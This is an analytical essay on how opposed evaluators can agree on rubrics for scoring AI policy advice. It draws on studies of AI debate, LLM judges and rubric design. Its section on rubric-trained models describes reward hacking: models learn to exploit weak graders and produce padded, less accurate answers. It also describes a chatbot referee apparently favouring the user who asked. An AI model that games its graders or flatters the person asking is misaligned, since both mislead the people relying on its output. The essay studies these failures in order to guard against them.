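HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the largest experiment in scoring AI advice against written criteria. 262 physicians helped write rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. Each rubric lists things a good answer should or shouldn't include, with a weight from −10 to 10. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The physicians fixed the weights in advance and nobody can override the total, so the only judgment left in scoring is how to interpret each criterion.

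To check the model's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that several physicians had already endorsed as important. The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations did not go through the same check, so there is less reason to be confident that a second physician would have read them the same way.

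HealthBench did not group its physicians by their prior beliefs about the treatments in question, and no published study of expert-written rubrics for AI answers seems to have grouped its raters this way. Existing studies therefore show how often experts agree about a criterion, but not whether experts with opposing beliefs agree less often than those with similar ones.

High agreement between raters does not by itself show that a rubric keeps priors out of the scores. Three supporters of export controls might agree almost perfectly that a memo "takes the security threat seriously enough", but their agreement would reflect their shared prior more than the memo. To test the rubric, one would have to compare how often two raters from the same camp agree on each criterion with how often two raters from opposite camps do. If both rates were 80%, the remaining disagreement would be ordinary differences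 in reading. If they were 90% and 60%, priors would be affecting the scores, and the rates for each criterion would show which ones were affected.

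## Can an AI system organise, argue or arbitrate?

Comparing raters within and across camps takes many ratings, and adversarial collaboration is slow even without them. Kahneman and Klein took six or seven years to agree on when to trust expert intuition, but the trade ministry has a month. A language model could save time by drafting the claims and experiments, arguing each side's case to the officials, or deciding which side has the better case.

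### Drafting the experiments

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter between Kahneman and Hertwig, has since tried using AI to organise an adversarial collaboration, working with Tetlock, Clark and others. People who see a display of many faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to an ethnic minority. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, examined a disagreement about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

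The team used language models to extract and organise the competing claims from the debate, which helped to identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted the first experimental designs, which the human collaborators refined into two preregistered experiments.

The experiments independently varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities. Imagine two towns, one where group A is the minority and one where group B is. People from both towns see some displays with few A faces and others with few B faces. If people notice only what is rare in front of them, where they live shouldn't matter. If their surroundings matter too, people from the first town should overestimate A by more than people from the second town do, and overestimate B by less. A design with only one town couldn't separate the effect of surroundings from the possibility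 that A faces are easier to spot.

People generally overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. This is a good outcome, since only about a third of people in the earlier survey of those who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that either side had shifted.

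The AI's contribution is hard to judge. Mellers and colleagues point out that they did not compare their procedure with ordinary adversarial collaboration. The dispute also suited the method unusually well, because it was narrow and an experiment could test it directly. Proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory might not have converged however good the drafting was.

Opponents may find it easier to judge a design on its merits if a model drafted it instead of a rival, and this is the most plausible benefit of using one. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman each proposed extra experiments that favoured his own side, and opponents know to expect this. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. But a process can seem fair when it isn't. If the model summarises one camp's claim in a weaker form than the camp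 would accept, the experiments will test the weaker claim. Each camp should therefore correct the model's list of its claims before anyone drafts a design.

The trade officials could use a model to list their disagreements about export controls in an afternoon. It could read what each of them has written, and each official could then strike out any view it wrongly attributes to him.

### Choosing an experiment by formula

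Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, also replaced the opponents. Their system compares three theories of how people learn to sort things into categories. In the generalized context model (GCM), people compare a new item with examples they remember. In RULEX, they use a simple rule and memorise the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and start a new cluster when an item surprises them.

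Each theory has a language-model agent to represent it, and the system works in cycles:

1. A program-writing tool, itself based on a language model, turns each theory into one or more models that make numerical predictions. This happens once, before the first cycle.
2. The system works out where those predictions differ, and the agents propose experiments that would exploit the differences.
3. The system discards badly formed proposals and runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain.
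4. It updates the probability of each theory. The agents interpret the result and criticise the rival theories, and they may revise their own parameters and auxiliary claims before the next cycle.

Expected information gain has the same formula as the Forecasting Research Institute's value of information, with theories in place of a catastrophe and an experiment in place of a crux. The logarithms are base 2, so the result is in bits.

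Suppose two theories are equally likely. In one possible experiment, the first theory gives a certain result an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%. In another, the chances are 60% and 50%. The first experiment has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits and the second 0.007, so the system would run the first, whichever agent proposed it.

The formula can only score disagreements that the theories already predict. Before the joint Linda experiment, neither Kahneman nor Hertwig thought the unrelated filler question mattered, so an experiment comparing people with and without it would have scored close to zero. The filler question turned out to be the most interesting variable in the project.

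Chandramouli and colleagues tested the system only on simulated data. They generated answers from one theory at a time, made up to 40% of them random, and checked whether the system identified the theory. It always did when none of the answers were random. It identified GCM at every noise level and did well with SUSTAIN except at the highest. But it could not identify RULEX once more than 10% of the answers were random.

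The researchers suspect that the program-writing tool is biased towards models like GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, RULEX lost because the tool represented it less well. The same could happen to a human camp whose theory is harder to put into code, and the camp might not notice, because the formula looks neutral. Letting each camp write or approve its own model would help, though the process would be slower.

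A model can also help opponents write a joint text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes an AI mediator trained to draft and revise group statements on social and political issues. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

### Arguing both sides

Some AI safety researchers propose debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than continuing to defend one. The trade officials' problem is close to the question of whether debate works when the person judging already has an opinion.

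In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 121 fact-checked claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 Americans. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were skeptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

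Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, which was wrong about half the time. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. At the end, the judge decided again.

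| Share of correct judgements | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before a debate | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| After a debate | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Before a single adviser | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| After a single adviser | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| After a single adviser who was right | 86% | 82% |
| After a single adviser who was wrong | 29% | 47% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the paper's more detailed breakdown.)

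According to the abstract, the final gap between debate and the single adviser was 15.2% in debate's favour for mainstream judges and 4.7% for skeptics. The gap for skeptics was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about 7 percentage points, and the gaps differed because the single adviser made mainstream judges worse and skeptics slightly better. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a confident AI system, which would help them whenever the system is wrong.

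The single-adviser result is worrying for a ministry that reads one memo from one system. About half of the judges who had the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it, and among mainstream judges the share was 60%.

But debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. If judges reacted as they did here, an adviser who was right about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did. Current systems are probably right more often than that on many factual questions, though people seldom know how often an adviser is right about export controls.

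The comparison is also uneven, because the debate judges were a select group with practice at the task. All 68 people judged the single adviser first, and the researchers then invited back 51 for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' accuracy before each debate was only slightly higher than in the first phase, which is reassuring, but they may still have been better at learning from arguments.

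Judges' confidence still matched the truth poorly in both conditions. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 judges would have scored by always saying 50%.

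The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate claims and reports an overall lead for debate of 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so it was presumably smaller on climate.

Debate may also reduce a judge's tendency to say yes on non-political subjects. In one of the coding tests in the LessWrong post *When does debate help a weak judge*, 74% of the proposed solutions were correct. The AI judge accepted 86% of all the solutions after hearing a single adviser and 79% after a debate.

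### Were the judges' priors really at work?

The two groups of human judges had very different opinions about the pandemic, but they were almost equally accurate about the claims before hearing any arguments. This isn't surprising for a claim like "men often have more antibodies than women after exposure", because someone's opinion of vaccines gives them little reason to lean either way. The experiment included people with strong priors, but those priors may not have been relevant to many of the questions.

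Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the groups agreed. Two groups that are each right on 70% of the claims could disagree on up to 60% of them if they are wrong about different claims. For the trade officials, agreement is what matters, because there is no fact-checked answer to score them against.

Rahman and colleagues also built simulated judges by giving GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic beliefs of the human participants. After a debate, these were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o with no assigned identity was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges 70.1%. The accuracy figures for the simulated judges combine mainstream and skeptical identities, but the researchers did report by belief how often the AI judges agreed with the human ones:

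| Agreement with the human judges | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no assigned identity | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, assigned identity | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Single adviser, no assigned identity | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Single adviser, assigned identity | 67.4% | 62.0% |

After a debate, a simulated skeptic matched real skeptics less well than plain GPT-4o did. Simulated judges overall agreed with people 66% of the time after a debate, but two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The simulation therefore captured little of how particular people judge. Rahman and colleagues see promise in using simulated judges to supervise AI systems, and the judges' accuracy supports this. But the ministry couldn't use a simulated opponent of export controls to find out how the real opponent would score a memo.

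### Hanson's proposal for an AI judge

The economist Robin Hanson wants a language model to decide who is right, a power the arbiter doesn't have in Kahneman's procedure. He argues in *LLM-judged policy debates* that conventional wisdom about policy often conflicts with details that experts know, but people accuse the experts who say so of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional wisdom when simply asked about a policy. They can also supply most of the conflicting details, but they don't take the conflict into account until someone points it out.

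In Hanson's draft procedure, two debaters argue and a model judges. All three begin by publishing their position on an agreed claim, which is a summary of under 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words, citing expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and a new position. After three rounds, the model's last position is the verdict. Hanson thinks three rounds are enough to make the model address the conflict between its first answer and what the experts know.

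This design helpfully lets everyone see the model's position before and after each round, so they can tell which exchange changed it, but not why. A model trained on ratings that reward agreement might change its position because a debater gave it a good source, or because he kept insisting. One of Hanson's readers suspected that such debates would become "a game of magic phrases".

Another reader doubted Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse language models of political bias, since all sides already accuse them of it. He added that the accusation is impossible to refute because observers can't trace how a model reached its answer. This objection is partly right, but people can't inspect a human judge's reasoning either, and they can rerun a model under different conditions if they agreed on those conditions first.

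Hanson also suggests training the model beforehand on a framework that all participants accept, such as economic efficiency, so that they don't have to argue about it each time. In the export control dispute, choosing the framework might decide the outcome. The supporter cares mostly about security, and a judge that counts only economic gains and losses would probably rule against him whatever his analysis showed.

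### The psychologist who won 5–4

In *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack complains that adversarial collaborations often end with both sides asking for more research, and suggests that AI could declare a winner. He tried this on his own dispute with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet about z-curve, a statistical method Schimmack had helped develop to estimate how many unfavourable results researchers have left unpublished. Van Zwet had posted simulations in which the method failed, and the two had argued in the comments.

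Ulrich Schimmack asked ChatGPT to referee his exchange with Erik van Zwet. It wrote a football report with a final score of "Ulrich 5 – 4 Erik" and told Schimmack he had won on substance. It then advised him not to reply again, and to bring any new simulations from van Zwet to the chat first.

Schimmack called the report neutral and balanced, and argued that AI's main strength is that "it does not care about the outcome of the game". There is some evidence for this, as ChatGPT credited van Zwet with four good points and criticised Schimmack twice for his tone. ChatGPT's view that the method fails only in unrealistic cases may also be correct.

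A judge can favour someone without caring who wins, and training on people's ratings can bias a model towards the person asking. ChatGPT also addressed Schimmack as "you" throughout, so it was writing for one of the two parties. One report is not enough to tell whether that affected the verdict.

ChatGPT chose its scoring categories after reading the exchange and counted every goal equally, although it described one of van Zwet's as his strongest technical contribution. One of Schimmack's five goals was for a third person's comment, with Schimmack credited with the assist. Without that goal, the score would be 4–4. ChatGPT also listed two own goals for Schimmack and three for van Zwet but left them out of the score. Counting them for the opposing side, as football does, would make the score 8–6 to Schimmack.

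### What both sides would have to agree first

If Schimmack and van Zwet had wanted a verdict that both could accept, they would have needed to agree on several things before anyone consulted a chatbot.

The two parties would first need to choose the exact model version and settings, because a later version may give a different verdict. The model should have no memory of earlier conversations with either party. Schimmack published neither the version he used nor his prompt, so van Zwet can't repeat the test.

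The prompt should describe the dispute in the third person and not reveal who is asking. Both sides should approve every word of it, including the criteria and their weights. They should also agree in advance on which texts the model will read, so that the side preparing them can't leave out a reply that weakens its case.

The order of the arguments can also matter. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge varied with whether the correct debater spoke first, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was less sensitive to order. The simplest remedy is to run every comparison in both orders.

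The last thing to settle is a test with the sides swapped, in which the model sees the same arguments with the names exchanged. Suppose the two trade officials each write a case about the memo and a model judges the cases many times. The table shows how often it prefers the supporter's text. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Supporter's text comes first | Supporter's text comes second |
|---|---|---|
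| Correct names on the texts | 85% | 55% |
| Names exchanged | 65% | 35% |

The supporter wins 60% of the time across all four versions, but someone who ran only the first would report an overwhelming win for him. Coming first raises a text's win rate by 30 percentage points and carrying the supporter's name raises it by 20, so both effects are larger than his 10-point margin over an even split. The officials should decide in advance how large these effects must be for them to throw out the verdict. Removing the names would also help, though a model may recognise a well-known author from his style.

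In Schimmack's dispute, van Zwet could have tried an even simpler swap by giving the same model the same prompt from his own account. If the output had named him the winner, that would have suggested that ChatGPT's verdict may have depended on who was asking.

The two sides also have to agree on the number of runs in advance and publish all of them. If a model is equally likely to favour either side on each run, someone who privately asks it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable verdict to show people. A human arbiter who holds the data could prevent this by doing the runs.

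None of these tests would show whether the model already favours export controls. A model that did would prefer the supporter's text in either order and under either name, but so would a fair judge if the supporter's case were better. Hanson's first step helps because the model publishes its position before it reads anything. Suppose it starts at 70 out of 100 in favour of controls and ends at 60. The verdict still supports controls, but the arguments moved the model towards the opponent. The officials would have to agree in advance whether the final position or the movement decides who wins.

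## How would two opposed evaluators rate one piece of AI advice?

The trade officials have to agree on the terms first, whether they use an AI judge or score the memo themselves. The procedure proposed below is for scoring it themselves, and it combines Kahneman's protocol with later findings on where prior beliefs influence scores. Researchers have tried several of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on AI advice.

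*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports a survey that is the closest thing to a trial. In it, 7,434 Americans each rated AI answers on four of 20 contested political issues, using seven approval statements and without knowing which model had written each answer. Approval was around 0.75 when the answer took the participant's side and below 0.5 when it took the other side. But every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so opponents can approve of the same text. The survey shows how far apart opponents start, but because participants rated alone and did not negotiate any criteria, it doesn't show how much closer an agreed rubric would bring them.

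Studies with expert raters mostly don't test how opposed evaluators would rate the same advice. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), PhD candidates in public policy and an AI judge scored the same answers with the same rubric, and their scores were within a point of each other 94% of the time. This suggests that the AI judge can stand in for the candidates, but candidates who disagree about a policy might still disagree about the answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts separately labelled AI answers as neutral or not, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The two experts' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On political lean it was 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The senior expert could decide which of the two was right, which the arbiter in the proposal can't do.

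### Choosing the opponents and the arbiter

The ministry needs two people who can work together and have already taken opposite positions on export controls, preferably in writing. Participants in earlier collaborations told Isch and colleagues to choose opponents carefully and to look for curiosity and a willingness to learn. If the best-known advocate of a view refuses, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting one of that person's more distant collaborators.

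Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* recommends a different kind of panel. The company, which runs expert evaluations of AI models, argues that experts who can set aside their priors matter more than equal numbers from each side, and that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure. It has an interest in this argument because it is describing its own panel. The point about reputation has some merit, since a silly score would embarrass an official whose name appears next to it. But a well-known supporter of controls may also find it embarrassing to give a memo in favour of them a 4. An outsider can also verify a written position more easily than they can verify that someone reasons dispassionately. In the hiring replication, the people who considered themselves especially objective were the ones who tended to choose slanted criteria.

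The arbiter should have no known position on controls and no authority over either official's career. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from wargames to the grading of AI systems, describes the adjudicator as the dominant player in the game and recommends opening the judging record to audit. The proposal goes further by leaving the arbiter as little as possible to decide.

All three then sign a short agreement to publish the scores, whatever they are. One participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues said such agreements serve "almost as a contract".

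### Agreeing on criteria, weights and anchors

Before either official sees the memo, each drafts a list of criteria, and the arbiter merges the two lists. Suppose they settle on three: whether the evidence is accurate, how well the memo treats the best counter-argument, and whether it states the conditions under which its recommendation would be wrong. None of these measures whether the recommendation is right. Either official can veto a criterion that only one conclusion could satisfy.

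A veto works only if someone notices the slant, so the officials should also test the rubric. *Thumb on the scale* suggests that evaluators should show an AI system could have done otherwise before claiming it "chose" a behaviour. The equivalent test here is to write one short practice memo for controls and one against, each meant to score well on every criterion. If nobody can write a memo against controls that gets high marks, the rubric favours controls.

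The officials also need to check whether they mean the same thing by each criterion. Blohm, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, drew on the experience of 15 adversarial teams in computational neuroscience. Many teams found that their disputes came partly from using the same words differently, even basic ones like "representation". In the trade ministry, "accurate" could mean that the memo's figures match its sources, or that the memo includes the figures that matter most.

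Anchors deal with this. To write them, the officials can score about six practice memos on other trade decisions without any definitions and compare the results. They can then score the same memos again using the anchors. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) used this design with two AI models that rated political actors on a set of scales. Adding definitions narrowed the average gap between the models from 2.81 to 2.50 points and raised the correlation between their ratings from 0.81 to 0.89. Comparing the two rounds shows how much difference the rubric makes, but as the paper points out, it can't show whether the raters have moved towards the right answer or just towards the anchor.

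An anchor for the third criterion, on a scale from 0 to 10, might read as follows:

- 2: the memo says that the outcome is uncertain.
- 5: it names an event that would show the recommendation was wrong, and how the ministry would notice it.
- 8: it also gives a date by which the ministry would know, and says what to do then.

The officials fix the weights after the practice round, when they know what the criteria mean. If they can't agree, they can average their two proposals. The average is a compromise and isn't necessarily correct, but neither official can change it after reading the memo.

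Finally, each official writes down a concession for every criterion and for the total. For example, the opponent might promise to score evidence at least a 7 if the memo cites a public commitment by both of the other supplier countries. If he made a concession on only one criterion, he might just resist on another.

### Scoring, ruling and publishing

Each official scores the memo alone, one criterion at a time, and quotes the passage that justifies each score. The arbiter reveals the totals only when the scores are final, and records each official's overall mark separately.

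The arbiter rules only on breaches of the rubric. Suppose the opponent gives a 2 for "states the conditions for being wrong" and explains that the conditions in the memo are unrealistic. Under the anchor, the score depends on whether the memo names a condition, so the arbiter sends it back. If the opponent gives a 6 for evidence because he thinks one source is weak, the arbiter lets the score stand even if a 7 seems fairer, because choosing between the two would make the arbiter a third evaluator with his own prior.

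The ministry then publishes both sets of scores, the reasons, and who held which position. Publishing only an average would hide the most useful information. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. One scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, so they consistently applied different standards. According to the paper, the average of such ratings represents no expert's clinical judgement. Blohm and colleagues similarly suggest that joint papers label whose position each passage states, or present the disagreement as a dialogue.

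### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. On his own, the supporter of controls would give accuracy of evidence a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each. The opponent would give accuracy 0.2 and the others 0.4 each. Their joint weights are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for each of the others. The scores are listed in the order evidence, counter-argument, conditions for being wrong.

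| Stage | Supporter's scores | Supporter's total | Opponent's scores | Opponent's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights, no anchors | 8, 6, 5 | 7.0 | 6, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Joint weights, no anchors | 8, 6, 5 | 6.5 | 6, 3, 3 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Joint weights and agreed anchors | 7, 5, 4 | 5.5 | 6, 4, 4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

In a real run, the officials would produce only the last row. The first two rows show what they would have done without an agreement.

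Both officials think the evidence is the best part of the memo. The supporter gives it most of the weight, while the opponent gives most of the weight to the weaker parts, which makes a moderate disagreement look large. Agreeing on the weights narrows the gap by 1.1 points, and using the anchors narrows it by another 1.6. For example, the memo says that controls will fail unless two other countries join, but not how the ministry would notice if those countries dropped out. That falls just short of the anchor for a 5 on the conditions for being wrong, so both officials give it a 4.

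The remaining 0.7 comes from a one-point difference on the evidence and another on the counter-argument. The supporter and the opponent can each point to a passage that the ministry can read.

The average of the two totals hardly changes, from 5.3 in the first row to 5.15 in the last, so the work would add very little for a ministry that only wanted an average. The ministry does learn that both officials find the memo weak on the conditions under which its advice would be wrong, which it could ask the AI system to fix.

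### The same officials and the opposite conclusion

A gap of 0.7 could mean that the supporter likes the memo's conclusion, or that he is a generous marker. To distinguish the two, the arbiter has both officials score a second memo of similar quality that recommends against controls. The supporter gives it 4.9 and the opponent 5.4, so the gap (the supporter's score minus the opponent's) is now −0.5.

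Let $L$ be how much more lenient the supporter is in general, and $C$ the part of the gap that follows the conclusion. The conclusion works in the supporter's favour in the first memo and against it in the second, so

$$L + C = 0.7, \qquad L - C = -0.5$$

Half the difference between the two gaps gives $C = 0.6$, and half their sum gives $L = 0.1$. Almost all of the remaining disagreement about the first memo comes from its conclusion. The agreed weights and anchors have greatly reduced the prior-agreement effect but have not removed it.

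This calculation works even if the two memos differ in quality. If one is better, both officials should score it higher, and the difference disappears when the ministry subtracts one official's score from the other's. Equal quality matters only for working out how much of the bias is each official's. If the memos are equally good, each official favours his own side by 0.6 points. If the memo in favour of controls deserved 0.4 points more, most of the supporter's preference would be justified, and most of the bias would be the opponent's.

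One pair of memos is too few to estimate $C$ reliably. Suppose an official who scored the same memo on different days would typically be half a point off his own average. The estimate would then have a standard error of 0.5, so a result of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. With six pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.2.

Even a reliable 0.6 could come from reasonable priors, but the ministry can still use the number. If it has only the supporter's scores, it shouldn't treat a half-point lead for a memo that favours controls as a sign of better advice.

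### Errors that both officials share

Suppose both officials accept the memo's claim that the rival would need most of a decade to build its own machines, because they read it in the same intelligence report. Both will give the memo high marks for evidence even if the report is wrong. The gap between their marks and $C$ will both be small, because every number in the worked example measures disagreement.

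Something like this happens with AI judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), AI judges who each wrote their own rubric barely agreed, with an average correlation of about 0.24. A shared rubric structure raised the correlation to about 0.62, and the paper attributes roughly 62% of the judges' total agreement to that structure. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. AI models probably share more of their mistakes than two officials from opposite camps do, so these results may overstate the danger for the ministry.

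Choosing opponents protects against errors that only one camp makes, because each official has a motive to check the other's favourite sources. To catch errors that both make, the ministry needs someone outside the argument. *Thumb on the scale* recommends an audit by someone who did not write the rubric, and checking answer keys against primary sources only. Blohm and colleagues report that some of their teams discovered a third view that both sides opposed. Someone who holds such a view would be a good auditor. In the trade ministry, this might be an engineer who thinks that the rival could build the machines in three years and that both officials have the wrong timeframe.

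### Criteria that are easy to agree on

The officials could also agree too easily. They would give almost identical scores on "cites at least five sources" but learn almost nothing about the memo. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) measured how often three AI judges agreed about research plans, using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan handled all the stated requirements, but below 0.35 on whether it justified its approach well and on whether it overlooked any flaws. If the officials keep only the criteria on which they agree, they will tend to drop the ones that matter most for policy advice.

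Bargaining makes this worse, since each side has a reason to veto whatever might embarrass it. The team that studied political rigidity started with 44 measures and kept one. Blohm and colleagues warn that seeking middle ground can end up "watering down" a debate, and they advise teams to spell out their differences instead.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has long argued that a claim earns support only from a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, a post about a magazine article that recommends adversarial collaboration, she welcomes the article's appeal to this idea. The officials can test each of their criteria this way. The arbiter plants a flaw in a strong practice memo, such as an invented source or a missing counter-argument, and the officials score both versions. If the flaw doesn't lower the score on the criterion meant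 to catch it, they rewrite or drop the criterion.

The evaluators should also keep any important criterion they can't agree on and publish both scores. The rubric is meant to measure how good the advice is, and a target for agreement would tempt them to remove the hard questions.

### Other views and hidden values

Two officials don't represent every view on export controls. One participant told Isch and colleagues that adversarial collaboration pushes the idea that there are "two (and only two)" sides to an argument. A third official might think controls would work but damage relations with the other two supplier countries, and the first two might not think to ask about that. People who agree to work with an opponent may also be more moderate than those who refuse.

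The ministry can reduce this problem by using several pairs and reporting $C$ for each. It can also choose the pairs by how the officials have scored past memos, which is more reliable than asking for their opinions. Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate fact-checks of posts, works somewhat like this. It gives each rater a number based on their past ratings, and that number closely matches political leaning. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) used these numbers to sort raters into left, neutral and right, and compared how each group rated notes written by AI and by people. With enough old scores, the ministry could find the two officials who disagree most, who may not be the two who argue most in meetings. The result would still apply only to views that someone on the panel holds.

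The rubric could also hide the dispute about values that worried Tetlock. The supporter and the opponent might give the memo identical scores and still disagree about whether to follow it. Better scoring can't resolve that, but the officials can expose the disagreement by each stating how likely the controls would have to be to work before they would impose them. If the supporter says 30% and the opponent says 80%, but both think the controls have a 50% chance of working, they agree about the facts and the minister has to decide whose threshold to use. If the supporter puts the chance at 70% and the opponent at 20%, they still have a factual dispute, and it's worth looking for a crux.

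An official may not answer entirely honestly, because he could raise his threshold to hide a weak factual case. Writing his answers down before he reads the memo makes that harder.

### Models that learn the rubric

The rubric is at greater risk if developers start training AI systems on it, a method described in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In mathematics, developers can reward a model for reaching the correct answer. For questions without a single checkable answer, they use a list of weighted criteria instead, and an AI grader checks which ones the model's answer meets.

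Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model in this way on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grader's work. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, while with a strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or was just on the right topic.

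Using a strong grader did not fix problems with the rubric itself. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training had made the answers about a point more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding mistakes or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance is a plausible cause, though they didn't test it by changing the weights.

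The officials' rubric has the same imbalance. Two of its three criteria, which carry 60% of the weight, are about whether the memo discusses a counter-argument and states its conditions. A system trained on the rubric could learn to end every memo with a paragraph of standard objections and a list of things that might go wrong.

Whether this would happen with policy memos is uncertain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found damage in medicine, where the trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written. But in dialogue and writing tasks, AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on policy advice, and in both studies the judges without a rubric were AI models too.

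Researchers have proposed several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step so that the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list. *PReMISE* (2026) tests a rubric by having one model write answers designed to exploit it. A second model examines each answer that scores at least 7 out of 10 and decides whether it deserved the score.

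The officials could use the *PReMISE* test without training anything. They would ask an AI system to write the emptiest memo it can that still scores a 7, and if it succeeds, they would rewrite the anchors. They could also subtract points for false claims and padding.

The separate overall marks are another check and serve the same purpose as the judges without a rubric. If rubric totals rise from one version of the AI system to the next while both officials' overall marks fall, the system has probably learned the rubric's wording. One official's mark could fall because newer memos reach conclusions he dislikes, but that is unlikely to lower both.

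Publishing the anchors makes gaming easier, but keeping them secret would prevent outsiders from checking the scores. The ministry could publish them after each round and write new ones for the next, but this adds work to an already laborious procedure.

### What it costs, and when to pay

There don't seem to be any published figures for how many expert hours it takes to write a rubric jointly. Blohm and colleagues describe kick-off workshops of three to four hours, recommend meetings every week or two, and gave their teams six months to write a paper. The ministry has a month and doesn't need a paper. The table is a rough estimate based on three people, and most of its entries are guesses.

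| Task | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting, three people for three hours | 9 |
| Drafting and merging the criteria | 7 |
| Scoring practice memos, agreeing on anchors and weights | 14 |
| Recording concessions | 3 |
| Outside audit of the rubric | 3 |
| **Total to set up** | **36** |
| For each pair of memos: scoring (4), preparing the opposite memo (1), checking key facts against sources (2), rulings and write-up (1) | 8 |

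One pair of memos would therefore take 44 hours and cost $6,600 at $150 an hour. Ten pairs would take 116 hours and cost $17,400. If the two officials simply read and marked the same 20 memos, each spending half an hour per memo, they would need 20 hours, so the full procedure costs nearly six times as much.

An AI judge could do some of the scoring, but the ministry shouldn't rely on a single one to choose between AI systems. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations with real comments from different interest groups. Repeating the analysis with two other AI judges produced the same pattern across the groups but a different ranking of the models.

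Whether the procedure is worth its cost depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much the better decision is worth. Suppose the ministry is choosing between two AI systems to advise it for several years, and thinks the better one would be worth $500,000 more to it. Ten pairs would be worth their cost if they had more than about a 3.5% chance of changing the choice for the better. They almost certainly wouldn't be worth it for one memo on a minor tariff.

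The ministry can often tell with little effort that it doesn't need the procedure. If both officials' unaided marks would lead to the same decision, the gap between them doesn't matter for now. If an outcome will show within weeks who was right, waiting takes less work. The procedure is most worthwhile when opponents' marks lead to different decisions, no outcome will settle the matter soon, and the ministry or a developer will use the ratings many times, as developers do when they train a system on them.

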